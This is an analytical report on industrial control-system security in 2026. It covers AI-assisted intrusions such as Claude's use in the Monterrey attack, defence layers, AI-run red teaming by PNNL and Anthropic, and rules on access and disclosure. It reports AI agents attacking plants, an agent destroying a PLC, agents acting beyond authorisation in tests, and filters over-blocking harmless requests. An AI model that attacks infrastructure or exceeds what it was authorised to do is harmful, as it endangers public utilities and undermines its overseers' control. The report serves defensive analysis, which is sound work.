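The Monterrey case is stronger evidence than the August advisory because investigators had a large set of the attacker's tools and could follow how Claude had revised them. The advisory does not explain how the agencies knew that AI had written the scripts. They may have kept good evidence secret, but outsiders cannot assess it.

The record leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and many failed attacks go unreported. The FBI's early count of seven states covered utilities that had noticed a problem and reported it. A locked controller is hard to miss, but a script that only reads a controller's memory may leave no visible sign. Some owners would not think to look because, as Proctor told Greig, a contractor may have connected their controllers to the internet without their knowledge.

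This can badly distort a count, as an invented example shows. Suppose attackers break into 200 plants in a year, 100 of them with AI, and the owners notice half of the intrusions of each kind. If investigators recognise AI's part in only one in ten of the AI intrusions that owners notice, they will record 5 intrusions with AI and 95 without. They would record the same numbers if attackers had used AI in only 10 of the 200 intrusions, owners had again noticed half of each kind, and investigators had recognised AI's part every time. The true share of intrusions using AI would be 50 per cent in the first scenario and 5 per cent in the second.

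Security companies choose which cases to publish, and AI attracts attention. Dragos offers its Monterrey report beside an advertisement for its monitoring platform, and the report's main advice is that plants need more monitoring inside their OT networks. Yet this commercial interest has not led Dragos to exaggerate every case. It dismissed ZionSiphon and complained that public discussion had amplified fear and hype about autonomous AI. It withheld the technical details of ZionSiphon's faults to avoid helping anyone repair the malware, which is sensible but makes its judgement harder to check.

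AI developers can examine the requests that attackers send to their models, which plant owners and security companies cannot see. The developer that reported a largely AI-run intrusion in November 2025 had this kind of access. A developer can show that someone asked about a controller and what the model answered, but it usually cannot see whether the answer worked or what happened at the plant. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no developer sees the requests.

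## What protects a plant after its network is breached

Attackers reached or approached the controls of many plants in 2026, but the public record shows little lasting physical damage. An intruder inside a plant's network still has to get past other protections before they can break a machine or make a tank overflow. These include software rules, separate equipment, and a staff member who can operate a switch by hand. Speed helps an attacker most against protections that depend on people reacting in time.

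### Separate networks and locked controllers

Owners can divide a plant's computers into zones, called segments, and allow only a few approved connections between them. In the town waterworks, the billing office might receive yesterday's water levels from the data historian, but no office computer could send a command to the pump's PLC. In their August advisory on Siemens controllers, NSA and its partner agencies recommended a buffer zone between IT and OT. They also suggested one-way gateways, which let records out and nothing in, for the historian where appropriate.

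Separating the office network from the control network keeps an intruder in the first from reaching the second. This works almost as well against a fast attacker as a slow one, because neither can use a connection that doesn't exist. An adaptable attacker benefits more from a connection the owner has forgotten, so the owner needs an accurate map of the network.

In practice the separation is often incomplete. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports an analysis by Forescout, which also found that OT devices often share segments with other company equipment. *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026), a Booz Allen article, warns that owners may be counting on gaps between networks that no longer exist. At one global manufacturer, Booz Allen traced 60 per cent of incidents of unknown origin to USB devices carried in by insiders.

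If an intruder reaches the control network, access rules can still prevent changes to a controller. The agencies recommended setting passwords, switching on write protection and letting only approved engineering computers connect. Some PLCs also have a key switch that blocks new programs until someone turns it at the cabinet. These protections work even if nobody notices the attack. In Monterrey, Claude's speed didn't help after it failed to guess the industrial server's password.

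CISA and its partners now promote a stricter version of these rules, called zero trust, which requires every user and device to show that it is authorized for each connection. Old equipment limits how fully owners can adopt it. Capra and colleagues point out that many controllers cannot run authentication software, so newer equipment placed in front of them has to do the checks.

### Monitoring

Monitoring can't stop an attack by itself, but it gives people a chance to disconnect an intruder and can end a campaign before the attacker tries again. Plants are in some ways easier to monitor than offices because their equipment exchanges the same messages all day. The agencies advised owners to look for connections outside maintenance hours and for changes without a matching work order. At the waterworks, a new pump program loaded at three in the morning should prompt a phone call.

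Faster attacks weaken detection more than any other layer. Booz Allen's agents reached a laboratory's control network in just over 16 minutes. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a SANS Institute survey of 330 professionals, reports that owners detected only 27 per cent of incidents in under six hours and 49 per cent within a day. In the 2026 survey, the share detected within a day was 41 per cent, according to *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026).

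Many owners also monitor little of the plant. Only 49 per cent of the 2025 respondents had detection designed for industrial systems, and 10 per cent had full coverage of the operators' screens and supervisory controls, where an intruder can start to affect the process. Better coverage costs money and, as the town's tank showed, can produce more false alarms than a small staff can investigate.

### Safety systems and mechanical devices

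A safety system, such as the second sensor on the town's tank, responds to the state of the process, whatever caused it. It needs no human decision, so an attacker's speed makes little difference. How well it protects against an adaptable attacker depends on how independent it is, with its own sensors, its own logic and no shared network. A safe shutdown still stops production, as happened at the Saudi plant when Triton triggered the plant's safety system.

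Mechanical devices have no program for an attacker to change. A relief valve opens when pressure overcomes its spring, and an overflow pipe carries water away once it reaches the pipe's mouth. Neither receives data, so neither becomes less useful when attackers get faster or cleverer. Engineers can also limit harm by choosing equipment with limited capacity, such as a chemical pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose.

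These devices protect only against the hazards their designers had in mind. An overflow pipe prevents damage to the tank from overfilling but doesn't protect the quality of the water in it. The devices also need inspection, because a blocked pipe can go unnoticed until the tank overfills.

Engineers estimate the combined value of independent layers by multiplying their chances of failure. Suppose ordinary faults would overfill the town's tank once every ten years if nothing intervened. Suppose also that the second sensor fails to stop the pump one time in 100, and that the overflow pipe turns out to be blocked one time in 100. The expected number of damaging overflows is then

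0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year

or one in 100,000 years. If attackers caused ten more such events a year, the figure would rise to about one in 1,000 years, although neither device had become any worse. More frequent attacks therefore matter even to a plant with good mechanical protection.

The calculation also shows how much it helps to keep the safety system independent of the PLC. The one-in-100 figure for the sensor describes random faults. If the safety system shared a network with the PLC, the owner could no longer assume that it would fail only at random during an attack. The owner could then count only on the pipe and should expect a damaging overflow about once in ten years, which is a hundred times as often because one layer is lost. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

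Few companies seem to examine cyberattacks this way. In the 2025 survey, 23 per cent of respondents said their continuity planning included OT cyber risks in engineering safety assessments. Some 29 per cent used engineering methods to identify and protect the functions whose failure would do the most harm.

### Running the plant by hand

Manual operation keeps a service going when the other layers have failed and the controls are unusable. At the waterworks, an operator would read a gauge on the tank and switch the pump at its own panel. The attacker's speed then matters much less than how long the staff can keep working this way. Two New Jersey utilities operated manually in the summer of 2026 without interrupting their customers' supply.

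The most widely quoted figure on manual operation comes from the SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026), the ninth edition of an annual survey. According to Zorz, SANS surveyed 696 practitioners, and only 15 per cent said their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without centralised control, for more than 48 hours. Another 34 per cent said they were partially capable, and 40 per cent did not know. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the 15 per cent as "fully capable".

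The result does not mean that 85 per cent of plants would fail. The largest group of respondents had no answer, which is worrying but may only mean that nobody had tried. The respondents were also individuals who chose to take part, so they may not represent industrial plants in general. Some processes are too fast or complex to run by hand for two days, however good the staff, and the safe course for those plants is to stop.

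Security chiefs were far more confident than the practitioners. All who answered expected the plant to keep running through a complete compromise of its IT, 38 per cent indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62 per cent temporarily on manual controls. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the chiefs answered a question about losing IT, while the practitioners had to imagine losing central control of the process. "Temporarily" could also mean less than 48 hours. SANS cautioned that the sample of security chiefs was smaller.

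But the leaders had little practical evidence for their confidence. Only 14 per cent reported routine technical tests, and only 58 per cent required plant managers, engineers and operators to attend exercises. Jason Christopher, who ran both this survey and the main one, warned against treating untested assumptions as capabilities. In the main survey, 68 per cent of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe risk.

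An earlier SANS Institute survey found that 56 per cent of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. Having such a plan is much easier than sustaining safe production for two days, so the figures do not imply a fall from 56 to 15 per cent.

Two days of manual operation may not be enough. In the 2025 survey, more than half of incidents took at least two days to fix after they were contained, and 19 per cent took over a month. Not all of those plants would have needed manual operation throughout, but a utility that can manage for 48 hours should also plan for a longer outage.

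### Why familiar measures remain undone

The August advisory's main measures are to list every controller, install critical security fixes, keep controllers off the internet, strengthen access rules and monitor for unauthorised activity. None is specific to AI. The agencies referred owners to *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, a fact sheet first issued by CISA, the FBI, the EPA and DOE in May 2025. Its five recommendations, as listed in WaterISAC's *CISA Fact Sheet*, are to remove OT from the public internet, replace default passwords, secure remote access, separate IT from OT, and practise manual operation.

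One reason owners have not done all this is the age of their equipment. Capra and colleagues say many OT devices last from 15 to more than 30 years, longer than NIST's typical figure. John Strand, who owns a security testing company, called the latest advice to plant owners great but said they had needed it 15 or 20 years ago. He told The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, that owners cannot separate some old systems from the rest of the network without serious operational problems.

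Many plants are short of money and staff. In a 2025 SANS survey, 60 per cent of respondents said a lack of internal resources prevented them from fully controlling remote access, and 46 per cent cited the limits of old systems. A small utility may have one person responsible for the pumps, the computers and customer complaints. That person can change a password in minutes but would have to hire a contractor to redesign the network.

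Contractors can also leave controllers exposed without the owner's knowledge, as the agencies warned. About a third of the 2025 respondents had no formal central list of remote access points, or no list at all, so they could have open connections that they don't know to close.

Even a free update is expensive if the plant has to stop production to install it. An owner who postpones the update avoids a definite loss of production but risks an attack. That can be reasonable for a month, but if the owner keeps postponing for several years, the controller ends up badly out of date.

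Large organisations neglect the basics too. Greig (2026) reported in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that only 7 of 22 US civilian agencies had fully met a White House requirement, due in September 2024, to list their networked OT and similar devices. In many buildings the facilities team owns the equipment and the chief information officer owns the network, so neither takes charge of securing the controls.

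### Whether the basics are enough

Some experts argue that basic protection defeats AI-assisted attackers as well as ordinary ones, and the intrusions of 2026 support them. Weak or missing passwords helped both the attackers who used AI-generated scripts and those who hit water systems in July with no known use of AI. The SANS Institute, discussing Dragos' 2026 report on OT security, wrote that the same intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage" in well-structured networks, and attributed the difference to structure rather than to tools or staffing.

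In the 2025 survey, sites under mandatory security rules had about as many incidents as other sites but roughly half the financial losses and safety effects. The rules may have limited the damage, but regulated companies may also be richer or better run. Only 22 per cent of the 330 respondents had suffered an incident, so the comparison is based on perhaps 70 cases.

The OT Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group whose members include security companies, is more pessimistic about existing defences. Its paper *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, argues that attackers using AI find weaknesses and target controllers too fast for traditional defences to keep up. The paper draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. It cites the SANS figure of 15 per cent to argue for making resilience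 a central aim of AI security policy.

Roundtables can show what practitioners fear, but not how fast attackers are. Comparing the speed of Booz Allen's agents with the time owners take to detect intruders gives better evidence. The slower detection in the 2026 survey also fits the argument, though nobody has shown that AI caused it. The Coalition's side has a strong case on patching. If attackers can turn a published weakness into working code in hours, a plant that waits months for an outage to install the patch is exposed for almost as long as before, but to many more people.

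Physical processes limit how quickly an intruder can cause damage. If the pump raises the water in the town's tank by 20 centimetres an hour, it takes four hours to rise from 4.2 metres to the rim at 5 metres, however quickly the intruder reached the PLC. An operator who checks a separate gauge every two hours would notice in time. But in the Singapore testbed, some water flows left their safe range within seconds, so only automatic protection could respond in time.

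The two sides are partly talking about different layers of defence. An owner can remove a controller from the internet, protect its program and fit a relief valve before an attack, and these measures keep most of their value against a fast attacker. Monitoring and patching depend on defenders acting in time. The Coalition itself recommends stronger basic security alongside AI-enabled defences and better preparation for disruption. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), security industry experts expected AI to help both attackers and defenders. AI could help defenders find an intruder faster, but a plant would need to be very sure of the system before letting it disconnect equipment on its own.

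For a small utility with little money, the evidence favours doing the basics first, because the attackers of 2026 repeatedly got in where the basics were missing. It's unclear how well the basics would protect a plant against the best agents, because there is no public case of a capable agent attacking a plant that had all of these layers in place.

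## The case for using AI attackers to test industrial defences

A plant's owner could test its defences against a capable AI agent by asking a trusted team to attack them with one. Security specialists call this kind of authorised attack red teaming. Red teaming that imitates a particular attacker or a known attack is called adversary emulation.

In 2020, Cary and Cebul urged the US government to support more research on how attackers could use machine learning against industrial systems. They headed this recommendation "Bolster defensive research" in their summary and "Bolster attack research" in the body of the paper. Both headings fit, because the researchers would study attacks to find weaknesses in the attackers' methods. Two national laboratories were already studying the subject from the defenders' side, and Cary and Cebul thought that research from the attackers' side might be as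 useful.

The testbed experiments give this argument some support, because attacking the equipment also helped researchers identify defences, such as rule-based checks and simple limits in the PLC.

Supporters of AI attackers want to go further and use them to test the defences of particular plants. Their argument rests on four claims:

- Attackers will use AI whatever defenders do.
- Experts who can test a plant by hand are scarce, slow and expensive.
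- Defenders can rerun an automated attack after each fix to see whether the fix worked.
- Defenders who find a weakness first can close it before an attacker uses it.

In August 2026, Booz Allen argued that the United States cannot use regulation to keep attackers from getting foreign and open-weight models, so its defenders have to prepare for the capabilities those models provide. The firm wants critical systems tested in exercises against current AI, with independent checks of the results and deadlines for fixing serious weaknesses.

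### Attackers already use AI

Few people now dispute that attackers use AI. The intruder in Monterrey used commercial models, and Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) reported that the attackers in the August advisory used AI both to get into controllers and for what they did afterwards.

Attackers also have a growing choice of models. The industrial security company Frenos gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to plan attacks on industrial systems. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three of the ten produced a successful plan in roughly 90 per cent of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded 36.2 per cent of the time and the best American one 5.2 per cent. The models made 2,520 attempts at complete plans, or about 252 each if Frenos divided them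 evenly, so chance explains little of the difference. But Frenos supplied information a real attacker would have to collect, and it tested plans rather than their execution. It also sells security products and did not name the models.

Defenders don't necessarily need AI attackers of their own. Doc McConnell, a former branch chief at CISA who now works for a security company, told Alspach that much of what his field had seen in OT required nothing particularly novel, and that AI mainly lets attackers do ordinary things faster and more often. Owners can find default passwords, for example, with a checklist.

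The supporters' best answer concerns rare equipment. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security pointed out in the same article that there might be only 12 of a given system in the world. Attackers used to have little reason to study a system they could attack so seldom, and security companies had little reason to develop protection for it. Wieczorek thinks AI has made both worthwhile, and put the attacker's cost at "$3 and three minutes". His figure is rhetorical, and Forescout's work on a single PLC cost far more. But if the cost is falling, owners of unusual equipment can rely less on its obscurity, and a general checklist may not cover its weaknesses.

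### The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's project

The best-known example of AI-run emulation against an industrial target comes from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), whose researchers had earlier tried reinforcement learning on a simulated building. In an undated description of this work, PNNL points out that planning such tests by hand is harder for plants than for ordinary networks, because the team must account for the physical process as well as the computers.

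Defenders often start with little more than a written account of an attack on someone else. According to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), turning such an account into a working copy of a sophisticated attack costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes up to several weeks. A company that has paid for this has little incentive to share the details with others who might face the same attack.

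In summer 2025 Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) worked with Anthropic to try to reconstruct attacks faster using Claude. The researchers built software around Claude that could reconstruct an attack from a plain English description. They tested it on a model of a water treatment plant that PNNL runs for CISA, using an attack with more than 100 steps. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, PNNL estimated that the reconstruction took three hours instead of weeks.

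This is the researchers' own estimate, and they did not report having a human team attempt the same attack for comparison. Neither organisation published how long it took to build the software around Claude, which would matter to anyone starting from scratch. The test used Claude Sonnet 4. Several generations of stronger models have come out since, so repeating the test today would probably be faster or need less preparation.

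The result measures speed and does not show that security improved. PNNL wrote in its release that defending the plant against the attack took three hours, while Anthropic wrote only that reconstructing the attack did. Anthropic's wording is safer, because neither organisation reported which weaknesses the exercise revealed, what anyone fixed, or whether the model plant resisted attacks better afterwards.

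Kristopher Willis, one of the researchers, gave a second estimate in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*. He said that a person had once needed 20 to 30 days to reproduce and check the methods in a ransomware gang's leaked manual, and that the new system could do it in about an hour. He was again estimating the labour saved, and an attacker with similar software could save as much.

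### Whether automation relieves the shortage of experts

Loc Truong, who led the project, told IT Brew (2026) that he expected small organisations in particular to find the system useful. They are the least able to pay for a team of specialists.

However, the project relied heavily on scarce expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that neither partner could have done the experiment alone, because the laboratory supplied specialist knowledge and a realistic plant to attack. Willis had competed in the finals of a leading hacking contest. A small utility has no model plant, and its only technician may not be able to tell a serious finding from a harmless one.

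In August, more than 100 technology, security and financial companies called for operators of critical infrastructure to have wider access to defensive AI. IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) reported its own advisers' view that the difficulty is in using such tools to become ready for attacks, which takes trained staff and sound basic security.

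Supporters can reply that not every utility needs its own testers. A national laboratory could reconstruct an attack once, try defences against it and send the findings to every utility with the same controllers. This would also avoid relying on companies to share findings they paid for, which they are reluctant to do. The approach would work better for weaknesses in widely used equipment than for those that arise from how one plant's engineers set it up.

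### Repeating the attack after each fix

Being able to repeat an attack may matter more than the speed of the first reconstruction. A utility that hires experts for a fortnight gets a report on the plant as it was during that fortnight. If the utility then changes a network rule, it has to hire them again to learn whether the change worked. When people rerun a reconstructed attack, they usually have to fix new errors by hand, whereas PNNL's system generates its own fixes. The intention is that the system attacks, defenders strengthen the target, and the system attacks again.

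The same method could check a vendor's security update. The researchers told SIGNAL Media that they wanted to find out whether an update closes a weakness or an attacker could still get around it. An owner who has waited months for an outage to install an update has good reason to want to know whether it works before restarting the plant.

But if defenders adjust their protections until a rerun of one particular attack fails, they may have stopped that attack and little else. An agent that varies its approach would be a better test than one that repeats the attack exactly, and a different agent or a human team would be better still for the final check.

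### How closely a model plant resembles the real one

PNNL's researchers attacked a model in an isolated environment. This is safe, but it is unclear how far the findings apply elsewhere. Truong called testing on other types of system an important next step.

Many owners also lack the information to build an accurate model. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 68 per cent of critical infrastructure leaders could not see every asset connected to their networks.

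An omission can make a model look more or less vulnerable than the real plant. If engineers model the town's waterworks without the overflow pipe, the AI attacker may "flood" a tank that would in fact have drained, but somebody who knows the site can correct this false alarm. If they leave out a modem that a contractor installed without telling anyone, the model may survive every attack while the real controller is open to the internet. This second error is worse because nobody has a reason to look for it, and attackers exploited connections that owners didn't know about in 2026.

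A model of a plant is therefore more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If an attack succeeds in the model, staff know what to check at the plant. If it fails, they learn only that it did not work under the conditions someone thought to include. Supporters' argument requires only that the model can reveal problems, but an owner who treats a passed test as proof of safety could end up worse off than one who never ran it.

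### The danger of testing a working plant

Testing the plant itself would remove most doubts about realism, but it could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, and Sabin reported that even a failed attack could interrupt essential operations. Forescout's agent destroyed a PLC by mistake in a laboratory, where the loss was tolerable. An AI agent might also do something its operators did not authorise, as agents have done in other tests.

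Owners can reduce the danger by dividing the test. An agent could attack the real office network and try to cross into the control network, with a physical break in the connection to stop it from going further. The team could then continue on a spare PLC or a model. Owners could also test during a planned outage, when the pump is off and the tank is isolated, although an outage is short and maintenance staff need the time too.

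Testing the protections one at a time can miss how they interact. Staff who see an alarm from a spare PLC on a bench also know that no water is rising, so their response is weak evidence of how they would act in a real emergency at night. Even so, most of Claude's route in Monterrey was through the office network, and an owner can test that part with less risk to the physical process.

Engineers and operators should have a decisive say in such tests. The specialists Alspach interviewed wanted OT staff to have a central role in deciding how plants use AI, because fixing a weakness may require interrupting the process. Wieczorek added that AI would not settle questions of trust and responsibility. Someone at the utility would still be accountable if an agent tripped a pump during a test.

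### Finding weaknesses that nobody can fix

A plant gains little from a list of weaknesses it can't repair. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing used AI to find many software flaws, but Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that this had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The company said that finding vulnerabilities had become easier than ever and that the hard part was what had to happen afterwards. It announced a programme that sends engineers as well as models to organisations defending OT. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of such infrastructure as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

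How much an AI agent speeds up the overall response to an attack depends on how long the repair takes. Suppose that reconstructing an attack on a town's waterworks takes 21 days by hand or three hours with an agent. The utility then either blocks the attack with a new network rule, which takes two days, or waits 90 days for an outage to install a software update.

| Repair | Total time with reconstruction by hand | Total time with an agent | Time saved |
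|---|---|---|---|
| New network rule | 23 days | About 2 days | 91 per cent |
| Update that needs an outage | 111 days | About 90 days | 19 per cent |

The agent saves three weeks in both cases. This removes most of the delay when the repair is quick, but a plant that needs a slow repair is still exposed for three months, and some old equipment will never receive an update.

The objection that owners can't always fix what a test finds is strong against a search for new software flaws but weaker against adversary emulation, which can also show what the defenders' monitoring misses. An owner who can't update a PLC may still be able to block the route to it, restrict which computers can change its program or add an alarm. Rerunning the attack would show whether any of these works. For an old plant, the most useful result of a test may be a list of such measures that have been tried against the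 attack, rather than another list of missing updates.

Defenders do not always find a weakness before attackers do, although the argument assumes they will. PNNL's system starts from a description of an attack, which often exists because somebody has already been a victim. In those cases the system helps protect other plants, which is valuable when one group moves from site to site, but it does not protect a plant from a method that nobody has described.

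### Testing or basic fixes

The argument about cost may be the hardest for supporters to answer. Nobody needs an AI attacker to find the exposed controllers and missing passwords behind the 2026 attacks on American water systems. Cary and Cebul themselves conceded that basic maintenance and software updates often make the biggest difference.

In October, Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute launched a $10 million programme to give up to 500 small utilities monitoring tools, help with installing them, and training, according to Greig (2026), in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*. That is an average of $20,000 per utility if all 500 places are filled. PNNL put the cost of reconstructing a single sophisticated attack by hand at tens of thousands of dollars, so a small utility could spend as much on learning about one attack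 as the whole package is worth.

AI changes this comparison by making the reconstruction cheaper. An AISI run against a simulated network cost about $85 in model fees. But the fee is only part of the price of a test, because specialists still have to prepare it, keep it safe and explain the results. The utility also has to pay for the repairs.

Testing might still be worthwhile if it prompts utilities to take basic security measures. A manager who has ignored the agencies' fact sheets may act after seeing an agent reach the pump's controls in 15 minutes. But a demonstration cannot help a utility that already knows what is wrong and has no money to fix it.

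The best use of money therefore depends on the plant. Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky proposed stronger defences for large utilities and hands-on help for small ones in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026). The same division works fairly well for AI-run testing. A large utility that has already separated its networks and secured its controllers can learn something from a capable AI attacker, but a small one with a PLC exposed to the internet would do better to disconnect the PLC first.

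### The missing evidence from real operators

No utility or manufacturer appears to have published measurements showing that AI-run testing made its plant harder to attack. Some may be keeping such results private, since a company gains little by describing its former weaknesses. The public case for these tests still relies on laboratory work and reasoning about what should help.

Booz Allen reports that coordinated measures to deceive attacking agents, such as feeding them false information, reduced the attackers' success by more than 95 per cent in its own tests. The firm gave few details of how it obtained the figure, and it sells a product for deceiving such agents.

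A pilot project in Texas could provide better evidence. The White House and the state launched Project Watershed 250 with local water utilities on 31 August 2026 (Texas Cyber Command, *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot*, 2026). It offers the utilities free AI tools, red teaming and help from private companies for six months (Abdullahi, *Project Watershed 250 Tests Texas Water Cyber Defenses*, 2026), so it should run until about the end of February 2027.

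The pilot's results are supposed to inform a possible national expansion, according to *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026). Yet ten days after the launch, *White House plans to take water cyber pilot into other sectors* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported plans to extend it beyond water. Officials may have good reasons to hurry, but they could not yet have known whether the pilot worked.

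Even if the utilities' defences improve during a pilot, it may not show whether AI red teaming was the cause, because the utilities receive several kinds of help at once. The improvement could instead come from an engineer who visited and changed the passwords. To isolate the effect of the AI-run tests, the organisers could give basic help to every utility and add the tests at half of them, chosen at random. Some months later, a different team would attack all of the utilities and record how far it got and how soon the staff noticed.

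## Who should have access to offensive AI and what should be published

Anyone who builds an AI attacker to test a plant also produces things a real attacker would want, such as software for running the agent, a working attack, or a list of flaws in equipment that other plants use. Somebody then has to decide who may use the model and how much of the work to publish. Some people favour open publication, so that all defenders can learn from the research and outsiders can check it. Others want to restrict access to the strongest models and leave dangerous details out of published results. A third group would stop some of the work because they expect it to do more harm than good.

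An organisation can hold more than one of these views. Anthropic restricts the Claude models with the strongest hacking skills. But when one of them attacked real systems during a test, Anthropic published the full record so that others could build on its analysis. It also paused some of its testing.

### The case for open publication

Z.ai and DeepSeek, the Chinese developers of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, practise a strong form of openness by releasing open-weight models. AISI lists several benefits of such models: users can run them privately and adapt them to their own work, the developer can't later change or withdraw them, and some safety research requires access to a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. A utility might prefer an open-weight model to avoid sending drawings of its plant to an outside company.

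Publishing findings and methods is a milder form of openness that has already helped research on industrial systems. Chen and colleagues published how well random settings worked on the Singapore testbeds, so readers can see that a third of the unsafe states required no machine learning. By contrast, outsiders have to trust Dragos' explanation of why ZionSiphon would not work and the US agencies' statement that AI wrote the scripts used against Siemens controllers.

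Attackers also read published research, and the Siemens scripts did draw on public information. This is a reason against open publication, but not a strong one, because those attackers relied on weak passwords, which keeping research secret would not have fixed. The case for openness would be much weaker if attacks on particular controllers repeatedly increased soon after researchers published a method, before owners had used the information.

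Releasing a model's weights is riskier than publishing a paper because the model can carry out attacks, not just describe them. AISI notes that after release the developer can never again monitor users, ban them or improve the safeguards, and that users can often remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of recent open-weight models.

### Flaws that stay open for years

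Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between publishing a flaw and hiding it. Whoever finds the flaw tells the product's maker privately, allows time for a fix, and only then publishes the details. Anthropic did this in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. For many flaws that had no fix yet, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a document. The hash does not reveal the document, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that it is the original. This lets Anthropic prove later what it knew in April without helping attackers in the meantime.

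Coordinated disclosure works well when the maker releases a fix and owners install it quickly. In industrial plants, either step may fail. Dragos found that 26 per cent of advisories on industrial flaws in 2025 included no patch or other protective measure from the maker. Nozomi Networks' *How CISOs Should Rethink OT/IoT Cybersecurity Priorities* refers to systems that owners cannot patch for "months, years or ever".

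Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the PLC that runs a town's pump and reports it in January. The maker releases a fix in April, but the utility can't install it until an outage the following January. If the researcher publishes a working attack in April, anyone can use it against the town for nine months. If she waits until every utility has installed the fix, she may never be able to publish. Even if she publishes nothing, a skilled attacker can learn about the flaw by comparing the old and new software to see what the maker changed.

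But the utility can't block the route to the PLC unless it knows that the flaw exists, which devices have it and what protective measures work. A redacted notice can provide all of this without including the working attack, so it gives owners most of the benefit of publication at much less risk.

Redaction makes it harder to check how serious a flaw is, and existing ratings are unreliable. Dragos found incorrect severity scores for 25 per cent of the industrial flaws listed in two US government databases in 2025. It also judged that only 2 per cent of flaws relevant to industrial systems needed immediate action, according to SecurityBrief. Owners therefore need somebody to identify the few urgent flaws. A government laboratory or another trusted reviewer could examine the full details in confidence and publish its own rating.

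AI puts more pressure on this system by finding flaws faster than people can deal with them. By June 2026, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, expects even experienced IT teams to struggle to keep up, and plants to struggle far more. If a manufacturer receives hundreds of reports at once, the researchers who sent them will have to either publish unfixed flaws or keep them secret for longer.

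### How Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access

Glasswing began in April with about 50 organisations, mostly outside the industrial world. In June Anthropic added about 150 more, including power and water organisations. The expansion partly met an objection in Nozomi Networks' *AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever* that a larger coalition would not automatically have expertise in industrial systems. Nozomi sells such expertise, but the objection is reasonable, because someone can find a flaw in a PLC's software without knowing what the PLC controls.

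Choosing who gets access also gives private companies a good deal of power. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A small utility is unlikely to out-lobby a bank or a software company, even if it would benefit more.

The companies rely on filters to prevent misuse by the general public. Anthropic released one model in June under two names. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners, while Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone but had strong filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems check each conversation and block the model from answering requests that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error when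 somebody tries to trick the filter. A plant engineer who asks how a controller would respond to a false reading may therefore be blocked, since an attacker could ask the same question.

Anthropic replaced its earlier arrangements for security professionals with three levels of access in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules:

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
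|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attack tests, adversary emulation, writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

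Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Operators of power stations and waterworks do not qualify on that basis alone, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most of them. The town's utility could therefore use Claude to investigate a suspicious program on its network, but not to attack its own controls. It could hire a testing firm, which would need its own access and separate approval to work for clients. These rules probably do little harm to a small utility, since it would usually do better to fix its passwords first. They could delay realistic testing at a large utility that is ready for it.

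The rules also ban physical-world damage at every level. This is sensible for tests of a working plant, but it is less clear how the ban applies to laboratory research, where an agent may break a spare PLC that the tester owns, as Forescout's agent did.

OpenAI has a similar system called Trusted Access for Cyber. As of May, vetted defenders could use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals. Only approved defenders of critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that would carry out tasks such as attack testing, according to The Decoder.

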